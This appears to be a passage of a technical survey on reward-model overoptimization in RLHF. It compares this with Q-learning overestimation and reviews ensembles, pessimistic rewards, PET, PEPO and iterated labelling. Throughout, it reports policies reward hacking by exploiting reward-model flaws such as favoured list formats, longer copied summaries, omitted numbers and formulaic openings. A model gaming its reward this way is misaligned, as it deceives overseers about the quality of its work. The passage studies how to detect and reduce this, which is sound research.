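Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much shared pretraining matters. Their 25 reward models of each size came from five pretraining runs, whose random seeds also determined the sample of training text. One reward model picked the best of n summaries, and the others scored its picks. At the largest size, the average scores were:

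| Responses sampled (n) | Model that made the choice | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the gap was 0.25 when measured with models that had the same pretraining and 0.53 when measured with models that had different pretraining. If the formula above applies and models with different pretraining make independent errors, the errors of models with the same pretraining have a correlation of about 0.53. That correlation is higher if the errors of models with different pretraining are also correlated. Larger reward models did not remove the overstatement. Measured with models that had different pretraining, it was 20% of the apparent gain at n = 64 for the smallest reward models and 24% for the largest.

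All of these reward models learned from the same human comparisons, so even the larger gap probably misses some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the RLHF policies. Its judgments showed more reward hacking than their largest reward model's scores did, and win rates based on those judgments fell as policies moved further from the reference policy.

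Bai and colleagues did the opposite, using separate comparisons but base models pretrained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the shared pretraining data limited the models' diversity and may have caused Bai and colleagues to underestimate reward hacking.

### When two halves of the data give the same mistake

Independence is hard to achieve in Q-learning too. Van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledged that Double DQN, which evaluates actions with an older copy of the same network, does not fully separate selection from evaluation. Separating them more fully leaves each estimator with less to learn from. In the experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues, separate training data made the agents only slightly worse when the two value functions shared most of a network, but much worse when the networks were entirely separate. Similarly, if a developer splits human comparisons in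 half, the reward model that trains the policy learns from half as many, and fewer comparisons generally mean more overoptimization.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows with a simple example that splitting the data may also achieve nothing. In the example, a treatment can have any strength t between 0 and 1. Its true benefit rises in a straight line to 10 at t = 0.9, then drops to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited, noiseless data on randomly chosen strengths but fits a straight line through the origin. The best fit, 9.5t, predicts the greatest benefit, 9.5, at full strength, where the true benefit is 0.

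A second analyst with a separate half of the data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction of 9.5. High accuracy on new data would not rule out the mistake either. If the peak lies at t = 0.99, the line's root-mean-square error is only about 0.6, yet it predicts a benefit of 9.95 at full strength. The large errors occur in a narrow range of strengths, and the optimizer selects a strength in that range.

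A more flexible model may not solve the problem. In their second example, the model can represent the truth exactly. People go to one of two places, A or B, and their outcomes depend on a personal trait but not on the place. Almost everyone in the data went to B, so it is hard to tell whether the trait matters everywhere or only at B. Regularization, which discourages large coefficients, divides the effect equally between the two explanations. The model then predicts that people with low values of the trait will do better at A and recommends sending them there. Models fitted to other samples divide the effect in almost the same way, so they predict almost the same false gain.

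Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations, with employment chances set so that every assignment would do equally well. A published method that used the same model both to choose and to evaluate assignments estimated an improvement of about 60%. Resampling the data to train several evaluation models still produced substantial false gains.

Double Q-learning works because it removes errors that differ between two samples of experience. Among a reward model's errors, only estimation noise differs in this way. Suppose the preference data is split in half to train two reward models, one to select responses and one to evaluate them. If labelers in both halves favour flattery, both models will overrate a flattering response, even though the second had no part in selecting it. A high score from the second model is therefore only weak evidence that a response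 is good, though a low score is still a useful warning.

### Rejecting the winner, or choosing differently

A second evaluation can change the outcome if the developer is free to reject the winner. Hu and Tang tested this in their self-improvement loops. The usual rule accepts the best rewrite of an instruction if it beats the current one. Under an alternative called select-then-confirm, the loop picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.

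This rule blocks more harmful changes, but also more helpful ones. Suppose that a loop considers a single change whose true effect is as large as the standard deviation of the measurement error on all the questions. On half the questions, the error is about 1.4 times larger. With normal errors, the chances of acceptance are:

| True effect of the change | Better on all questions together | Better on both halves |
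|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16% | 6% |
| Helpful | 84% | 58% |

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, loops that used select-then-confirm with 16 questions ended 1.6 points below loops that used the usual rule (standard error 1.2). In one of the four settings, the difference was 6.4 points. Loops that used a Bayesian rule requiring a positive posterior mean ended 2.1 points below those with the usual rule (standard error 1.1). Stricter rules had improved isolated decisions on fresh questions, mainly by accepting fewer changes, but this advantage did not carry over to complete runs.

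Reusing the same questions in every round may explain part of this. An instruction that the loop accepted partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those questions, and later rewrites have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in and suggest that it makes the usual rule more cautious than it appears. Using fresh questions in every round would remove the carried-over inflated score, but when Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs, it did not raise the final gain.

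Separate questions were more useful for measuring progress. When the loop reused the same 16 questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on questions the loop had never used. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, which took about a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was still as large as a typical gain, so one check of this size was not enough to tell whether a particular run had helped.

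*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* proposes a way to choose a policy that takes its later evaluation into account. The policies assign treatments to people, and the data come from an earlier policy that assigned treatments partly at random. To evaluate a new policy without relying on a model's predictions, analysts can weight each recorded outcome by the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment that was given, divided by the old policy's probability of choosing it. If the old policy chose a treatment 10% of the time and the new one always chooses it, outcomes under that treatment get a weight of 10 and the rest get a weight of 0. The estimate is unbiased, but it depends on only a tenth of the data and can be very noisy.

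The method therefore considers two quantities, the expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its later estimate. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the old one, shifting probability most where the predicted difference between treatments is large and the outcomes vary little. Among the best available compromises, a larger expected improvement always means a lower expected z-score, so the decision-maker must choose between a bigger gain and a better chance of confirming it.

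A KL penalty also favours policies near the old one, but it penalises a change equally whether or not the evidence for that change is reliable. The method's evaluation step is harder to transfer to RLHF because a trained policy's responses rarely appear word for word in the old comparisons, so there are almost no recorded outcomes to reweight.

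## Whether pessimism and ensembles carry over

A second reward model changes what a policy learns only if the reward depends on that model's scores. One option is to lower the reward for any response on which the two models disagree. Researchers working on action values adopted a similar idea after finding that Double Q-learning did not reduce overestimation enough.

### The lower of two critics

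Fujimoto and colleagues first tried to adapt Double DQN to actor-critic methods. The actor changes slowly, so the critic and its older copy gave nearly the same values, and the adaptation helped little. Two actors with two critics, as in the original Double Q-learning, did better but still overestimated values. The critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so their errors were not independent.

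Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, puts the lower of two estimates into the target:

target = r + γ min[Q₁(s', a'), Q₂(s', a')]

Here a' is the action the actor chooses in the next state. To save computation, a single actor can be trained to maximize Q₁ while both critics learn from this target. If Q₂ is higher than Q₁, the target is the same as it would be without a second critic. If Q₂ is lower, that suggests Q₁ is too high, and the target falls.

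Taking the lower of the two estimates tends to overcorrect. In the earlier example with three worthless actions, the value of the selected action averages 0 under the second estimate, which is correct, but −0.18 under the lower of the two. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this underestimation much less harmful than overestimation. The policy favors overestimated actions, so their inflated values enter the targets for earlier states. Underestimation errors tend not to spread this way because the policy avoids the affected actions.

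The minimum also favours states where the critics' estimates are reliable. When two critics have independent normal errors, the minimum is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. An action whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2 therefore loses 1.13 points on average, while one with a standard deviation of 0.5 loses 0.28.

Part of this reasoning applies to reward models. A frozen reward model has no bootstrapped targets through which errors could spread, but policy training still makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so the two kinds of error have different consequences. Underrating is also harmful, because the policy may never learn to give a good answer if its score is too low. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged, so pessimism can help only by lowering uncertain scores more than others.

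### Combining five reward models

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn an ensemble of reward models into a single reward: the mean of the scores, their minimum, and the mean minus λ times their variance. The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. Here are two responses, each scored by five reward models:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 4, 3, −1 |
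| Mean | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum | 1 | −1 |
| Variance | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.8 | 0.8 |

B ranks higher under the mean, while A ranks higher under the minimum and the variance penalty. If λ were below 0.25, B would rank higher under the variance penalty too. The right value of λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

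The table doesn't establish that A is better. The one score of −1 for B may reflect a real flaw that the other models' scores don't, or it may be wrong. Pessimism treats the first possibility as more important.

Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point. If one model scored every response to a prompt 5 points higher than the others, its score would almost never be the minimum, and the ensemble would effectively have one fewer member.

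### Ensembles trained on noisy labels

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setting like Gao's. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses, and proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters learned from the labels. In some experiments, the team reversed 25% of the labels, because human labelers often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score.

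The team ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance prevented overoptimization. Using the mean score still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the single-model average by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These scores were compared at the largest n, where overoptimization had already hurt the single models, so part of the improvement comes from avoiding that decline.

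In PPO without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing the variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse.

The scores give some evidence of how this works. When PPO maximized the mean with noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial level. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. So a policy trained on the mean does move towards responses on which the models' scores differ more, and the penalty limits this.

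### Ensembles trained on human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They used real human comparisons for most of their experiments and built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind came from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, while each member of the second kind came from a separate pretraining run.

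Ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately. With best-of-n and the largest reward models, summaries chosen by the ensemble's mean score beat the reference policy's summaries 90% of the time when the members were pretrained separately, and 87.3% of the time when they shared a pretraining run. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. A larger reward model judged these comparisons. In RLHF, the larger model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles, where it occurred only for the smallest reward models.

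The minimum did worse than the other rules overall, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The exception was summarization with smaller reward models, where the minimum and another rule that penalizes disagreement did slightly better.

Some flaws survived in every ensemble. In the comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses used a particular list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses used it. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. The individual reward models favored the same changes, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the flaws.

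Eisenstein and colleagues suggest as an explanation that ensembles can measure uncertainty well for cases close to the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training can move responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The two teams used different labels, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Reversing labels at random adds noise but no consistent preference for lists or length. Human labelers may have such preferences, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn them.

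### How much shared error remains

A simple formula gives the effect of correlated errors on an average. Suppose that J reward models each have an error with variance σ² and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives

Var(mean) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is σ²(0.2 + 0.48) = 0.68σ², compared with 0.2σ² for five independent models. The five correlated models therefore reduce variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would leave a variance of 0.6σ². This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that a fifth member added little to an ensemble of four.

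In the earlier best-of-16 example, where true values and errors both had a variance of 1, averaging has these effects:

| Reward models averaged | Variance of the error | True value of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Five, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 |

The minimum would not do better here. When errors are equally large on all responses, taking the minimum lowers every score by the same amount on average, which does not improve the ranking. The minimum is also noisier than the mean. With five independent errors of variance 1, it has a variance of 0.45, compared with 0.2 for the mean.

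The minimum becomes useful when some responses have larger errors than others. In the earlier example with unusual responses, 1% of responses had a true value of −2, and the standard deviation of their errors was 3 instead of 0.5. With 10,000 samples, the winner's average true value is approximately:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Mean of five | 3.8 | 1.0 |
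| Minimum of five | 3.7 | 3.0 |

If the errors are independent, averaging the models' scores removes enough error to solve the problem. If the errors are correlated, almost half of the responses chosen by mean score are still unusual. But the models' scores still differ more for unusual responses than for ordinary ones, so taking the minimum lowers the scores of unusual responses by 2.2 points on average and those of ordinary ones by only 0.4. Which rule works better depends on the errors, so the conflicting results for the mean and the minimum need not contradict each other.

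### What disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, limit the damage that selection can do with a given ensemble. Suppose that a system picks the highest-scoring of K responses, and that the ensemble's error averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The expected overstatement is then at most

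√(2v log K)

The proof replaces the winner's error with the largest error among the K responses, which is at least as high. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each error. Taking expectations and then logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2, and choosing t to minimize this expression gives the bound. On average, the winner's true value is also at most twice this bound below that of the best available response.

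With v = 1 and K = 16 samples, the bound is 2.35. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 reduce it to 1.94, but increasing K to 59 brings it back to 2.35. More search can therefore cancel the benefit of a correlated ensemble fairly quickly.

A developer needs to know v to apply the bound, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can determine it from the scores alone. Suppose five reward models all give a response a score of 3. The response may really be worth 3, or it may be worth 0, with every model overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based only on them can tell the cases apart. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty would all give this response a reward of 3.

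Low disagreement between reward models can be falsely reassuring, because more correlated errors reduce disagreement while making the mean score less reliable. For five models whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the average variance between their scores is 0.8(1 − ρ)σ². It falls from 0.8σ² for independent errors to 0.32σ² at a correlation of 0.6 and zero at a correlation of 1. Over the same range, the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.2σ² to σ².

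An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary, but it has its own errors. If a stronger model is the standard, its mistakes look like errors that all the ensemble members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separate reward model, can correct for this.

They also compared aggregation rules on 120 mathematics problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, while the minimum and the variance penalty each did so for 13. Ensembles of five did better than single models by about 3 percentage points on average and overstated quality less. The answers came from a small language model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish the rules.

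### What each rule assumes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may then choose a worse distribution q, but has to pay β for each nat by which q diverges from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can achieve:

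lowest value of [average reward under q + β KL(q ‖ p)] = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over p. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β. This costs σ²/(2β²) nats, or σ²/(2β) after multiplying by β. The result is

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). As β grows, the adversary has less influence and the formula approaches the mean of the ensemble's scores. As β approaches zero, it approaches their minimum. Using the mean therefore assumes that uncertainty can be ignored, while using the minimum assumes that the reward could be as low as the lowest score in the ensemble. Using the variance penalty assumes a roughly normal distribution.

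The last assumption matters when β is small. For response B, with scores of 5, 4, 4, 3 and −1, the exact formula at β = 1 gives 0.58 and the normal version gives 0.8. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the normal version gives −19, far below any of the five scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five models, with a typical error of about 71%.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, which removes λ as a separate setting. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. They present no training experiments, so we don't know whether this choice works better than tuning λ.

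Uncertainty does not always justify pessimism. The same paper derives an optimistic reward, μ + σ²/(2β), from a different starting point, treating exp(r/β) as a probability of success. A developer who only wants to maximize expected true reward minus the KL penalty should use μ, with no adjustment for uncertainty. Smith and Winkler likewise correct for the optimizer's curse by using the posterior mean, without a further deduction for uncertainty.

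But the mean of an ensemble is not a posterior mean, because averaging does not shrink the scores towards a prior. Suppose that true rewards have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the five models' errors are independent. If we estimate the size of the errors from the spread of the scores, response A's score shrinks from 2 to about 1.8 and response B's from 3 to about 1.4. Shrinkage therefore reverses the ranking, just as pessimism does. The two methods differ for uncertain responses with low scores, which shrinkage raises and pessimism lowers further, but best-of-n rarely picks those responses. Pessimism can thus act as a rough substitute for the Bayesian correction, though neither can correct an error that all the models share.

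### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* introduces PET, a method that needs no ensemble. PET starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. First, best-of-n picks the response that the current reward model scores highest. Then training lowers that response's score relative to a response from the reference policy, while requiring the reward model to keep predicting the labelers' choices in the original comparisons. This should reduce high scores that nothing in the data supports but preserve those that the comparisons support, because lowering the supported scores would make the predictions worse.

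The experiments used the Reddit summarization task and models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether the summaries beat human-written ones. With best-of-n sampling at n = 64, the win rate rose from 32.0% under the ordinary reward model to 39.2% under the pessimistic one. The gain was 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points for other values of n between 16 and 128.

PPO showed a larger contrast:

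| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, while the pessimistic one produced the best policy in the table. A policy can therefore move more than 100 nats from its starting point and still be good. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the best ordinary one, so on this task PET mainly replaced the KL penalty rather than improving on it. Using both made the policy worse, probably because they restrained it too much. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET with PPO scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

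PET resembles clipped double Q-learning less closely than an ensemble does, but it has the important advantage of lowering the scores of responses that optimization favors, even if an ensemble's models would have agreed on those scores. It still does not protect against bias in the labels. If labelers preferred flattery, a reward model that lowered the scores of flattering responses would predict the labelers' choices less accurately, so training would tend to preserve the bias.

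### A pessimistic ensemble without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, so it has no reward scores to lower. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the policies instead. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. It then adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest adjusted value from any policy.

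Suppose three policies give one response probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and all three give another response 30%. Averaging the probabilities favours the first response, by 33% to 30%, while taking the minimum favours the second, by 30% to 10%. To sample from the combined policy, the system draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability given by the member it was drawn from. If the members disagree strongly, the system has to reject many responses before it accepts one.

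For problems with a limited number of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO is competitive with any policy that the data cover well. Their measure of coverage is one plus the chi-squared divergence of that policy from the distribution that produced the data. If a good policy always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, the measure is 10. The comparable guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy, which might favour a response that makes up only a millionth of the data. PEPO can also be run without knowing the distribution that produced the data, unlike earlier pessimistic versions of DPO.

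Experiments with language models used a faster token-by-token approximation of PEPO. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. PEPO's best win rates were 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues. The responses in the training data came from a variety of other language models, which breaks an assumption behind the chi-squared method's guarantee.

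Two or three ensemble members were enough, and adding more made the two 7-billion-parameter models worse because each member was trained on less data. Double Q-learning has the same trade-off when it divides its experience between two value estimates.

### Penalizing responses unlike the data

Some methods for language models borrow offline Q-learning's penalty on unseen actions. This penalty does not depend on disagreement between ensemble members, so it could help where they all extrapolate wrongly.

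Dai and colleagues follow offline Q-learning most closely. They give unsupported tokens the lowest possible value. They train a language model to predict each next token in the reward model's training data, and count a token as supported if this model gives it a positive probability. Supported tokens get the usual bootstrapped target, so the penalty doesn't change their values under a policy that uses only supported tokens.

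In a test of whether support matters, the proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses from RLHF training and 58.1% of pairs of unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. The proxy was still right more often than chance on unsupported responses, so ruling them all out also discards some good ones.

A softer penalty depends on distance from the data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the reward model's last layer, which represents each response as a list of numbers e. Their measure of uncertainty is proportional to

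√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where the matrix M adds up the products eeᵀ over the responses in the comparisons, plus a small constant term. If the data contain 100 similar responses that point in one direction and a single response that points in another, the measure is about ten times as large in the second direction. It needs only one reward model.

Zhang and colleagues also avoid a form of excessive pessimism by looking for the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose two reward functions are plausible. One gives responses A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 3. Taking the minimum for each response values both at 1, but a policy that gives each response half the time earns 2 on average under either function.

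*From Curiosity to Caution* applies a penalty to best-of-n. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. Its errors tend to be larger on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the response's score. With 512 samples per problem, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%.

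Most of that gain did not require the reward model's score at all. Choosing the response with the smallest prediction error, and ignoring the score, gave 80.3%. On two other sets of problems, ignoring the score worked better than combining it with the penalty:

| Accuracy with 512 samples | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
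| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The reward model evidently predicted correctness poorly on the last two sets. Typical responses were safer there, but a method that always chooses them cannot find an unusually good response.

Staying close to the data may also fail to protect a policy that later trains online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a policy more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking during online training, when the policy begins to produce responses unlike those in the data.

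## What fresh labels do that target networks and longer returns cannot

Besides pessimism, value-based reinforcement learning uses remedies such as target networks, delayed policy updates and multi-step returns to limit how errors build up through bootstrapped targets. A standard reward model has no bootstrapped targets, so these remedies do almost nothing in RLHF. New human labels can correct a reward model, but they cost money and leave some of its errors in place.

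### Three ways to limit the build-up of errors

If a DQN agent computed its targets with the network it was training, every update would also move the targets. In a 2018 study of DQN variants, van Hasselt and colleagues show how this can make value estimates grow without limit. Their example has two states that share a single weight w, with estimated values w and 2w. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. If the agent updates only the first state and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. Raising w towards the target raises the target too, so the estimates keep growing.

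A target network supplies the targets. It is a copy of the network being trained, and it stays fixed between refreshes, which came every 2,500 agent steps in these experiments. In the example, w can rise to at most 1.8 times its old value between refreshes, which slows its growth but does not stop it. Fujimoto and colleagues compared fast and slow refreshing on the simulated robot Hopper. The value estimates settled at every speed when the policy was fixed, but fast refreshing made them diverge when the policy was learning from them.

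They therefore also delayed the policy updates, training the critic twice for each actor update so that the critic's errors could shrink before they affected the actor. Removing the delay from their full method lowered the average return on Hopper from 3,305 to 2,407 and on a four-legged robot from 4,185 to 3,754. It made little difference on two other robots.

Multi-step returns replace part of the estimate in the target with rewards that the agent actually received:

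target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(s', a')

Here s' is the state n steps later. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions and γ = 0.99, one-step targets gave an overestimate of 81. With ten-step targets, the agent takes one maximum every ten steps and multiplies it by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so the limit of the overestimate falls to about 7.7. In experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, the share of Q-learning runs with impossible value estimates fell from 94% with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets. *The Effect of Multi-step Methods on Overestimation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that longer returns also lowered the targets in DDPG. However, longer returns make the targets noisier, because each target adds up more random rewards.

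### Why a frozen reward model gives them nothing to repair

RLHF already takes target networks and delayed updates to their limit. The reward model finishes training before the policy's first update, then stays fixed throughout policy training, like a target network that is never refreshed.

A longer return doesn't help either. If the whole response is one action, the episode ends after one step and the return is just the reward-model score. Actual rewards help a Q-learning agent because they are correct, but in RLHF the reward itself contains the error.

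PPO's value network is an exception, because PPO usually bootstraps from it. Gao and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes as typical for RLHF. At that setting, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, so that token's update depends mostly on the network's predictions. On tasks that need long written reasoning, PPO got worse as soon as training began when it used this setting and a value network that started as a copy of the reward model. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that, for most of training on mathematics problems, the value network was close to chance at identifying the best next step.

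*VAPO* (2025) recommends training the value network on full returns (λ = 1), which removes the bias from bootstrapping. Longer returns therefore help in PPO too, but they only make the value network better at predicting the reward model's score, without making the score itself more accurate.

### What one comparison leaves open

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example of an error that new labels would correct. Response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have true rewards of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If C wins, the reward model can always reduce its loss by raising C's score further above A's. As training continues, the gap grows without limit, and the policy learns to produce C.

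Their method is meant to prevent this without collecting new labels. After each pass through the data, it replaces the recorded choices with softer labels, closer to the probabilities that the reward model currently predicts. The model soon learns the common comparison, so its predictions for A and B are nearly right. By then it has learned little from the rare comparison, so the label for that comparison moves towards the model's initial guess and gradually loses influence. Zhu and colleagues report that this improved reward learning in small simulated problems and with neural networks.

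Smoothing keeps the reward model from relying on a single comparison, but it can't show how good C is. If C had been the best response, smoothing would have discounted the evidence for it in the same way. A hundred new comparisons of A with C would put the gap between them at about 1, with a standard error of 0.23. The developer would know which comparisons to buy, because a policy trained on the faulty scores produces C often.

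An online Q-learning agent gets this kind of correction whenever it tries an overrated action. Developers of language models have to pay people for it. In iterated RLHF, they repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model and train the policy further. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a cheaper alternative that corrects the reward model for the policy's drift without new samples or labels. Like smoothing, it can only make better use of existing comparisons.

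### A formula for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their PPO formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to iterated RLHF. They divided a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, and assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The distances might add up because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of PPO steps. The final gold score is then

R = k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k)

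This is βd log k more than a single round would give. With the earlier made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.5. Continuing to d = 8 gives:

| Rounds (k) | Distance per round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 12.4 |

More rounds help because each new reward model puts the policy back on the early, steep part of the curve. But the formula can't hold for every k. If true rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved caps the gain at 1.41d, even with a perfect reward model. At d = 8 the cap is 11.3, and the formula exceeds it from k = 23 onwards. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to fail when rounds become too short, but did not know at what distance.

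The term αd does not depend on k, so Gao and colleagues infer that iteration does not reduce the errors they associate with α, such as regressional Goodhart. This conclusion follows from their assumption that α is constant. If developers add each round's labels to the earlier ones, the reward model learns from more data and its noise should fall, which could raise α as well.

### Four rounds with a gold model

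In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeler. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at such distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. This also gave the reward model more training data, which reduces overoptimization even in a single round.

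The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round. Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. When Wolf and colleagues continued the policy this way, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which they attribute to outputs that had become too uniform. When they restarted the policy each round and combined labels by the same rule, results improved in every round. Replacing the reward model therefore did not undo the damage to the policy, and the assumption that each round starts afresh on the same curve did not hold in this experiment.

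### New rounds with new errors

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to remove specific errors by retraining. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a counselor, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward-model score kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

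The team then created about 15,000 new pairs from responses sampled during training. In each pair, the rejected response had at least one of 20 known flaws and the preferred response had none. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons and retrained the reward model. Benchmark results again rose and then fell, and the new policy's flaws were mostly different from the old ones. Both reward models were about 78.5% accurate on test comparisons, so test accuracy did not reveal either problem.

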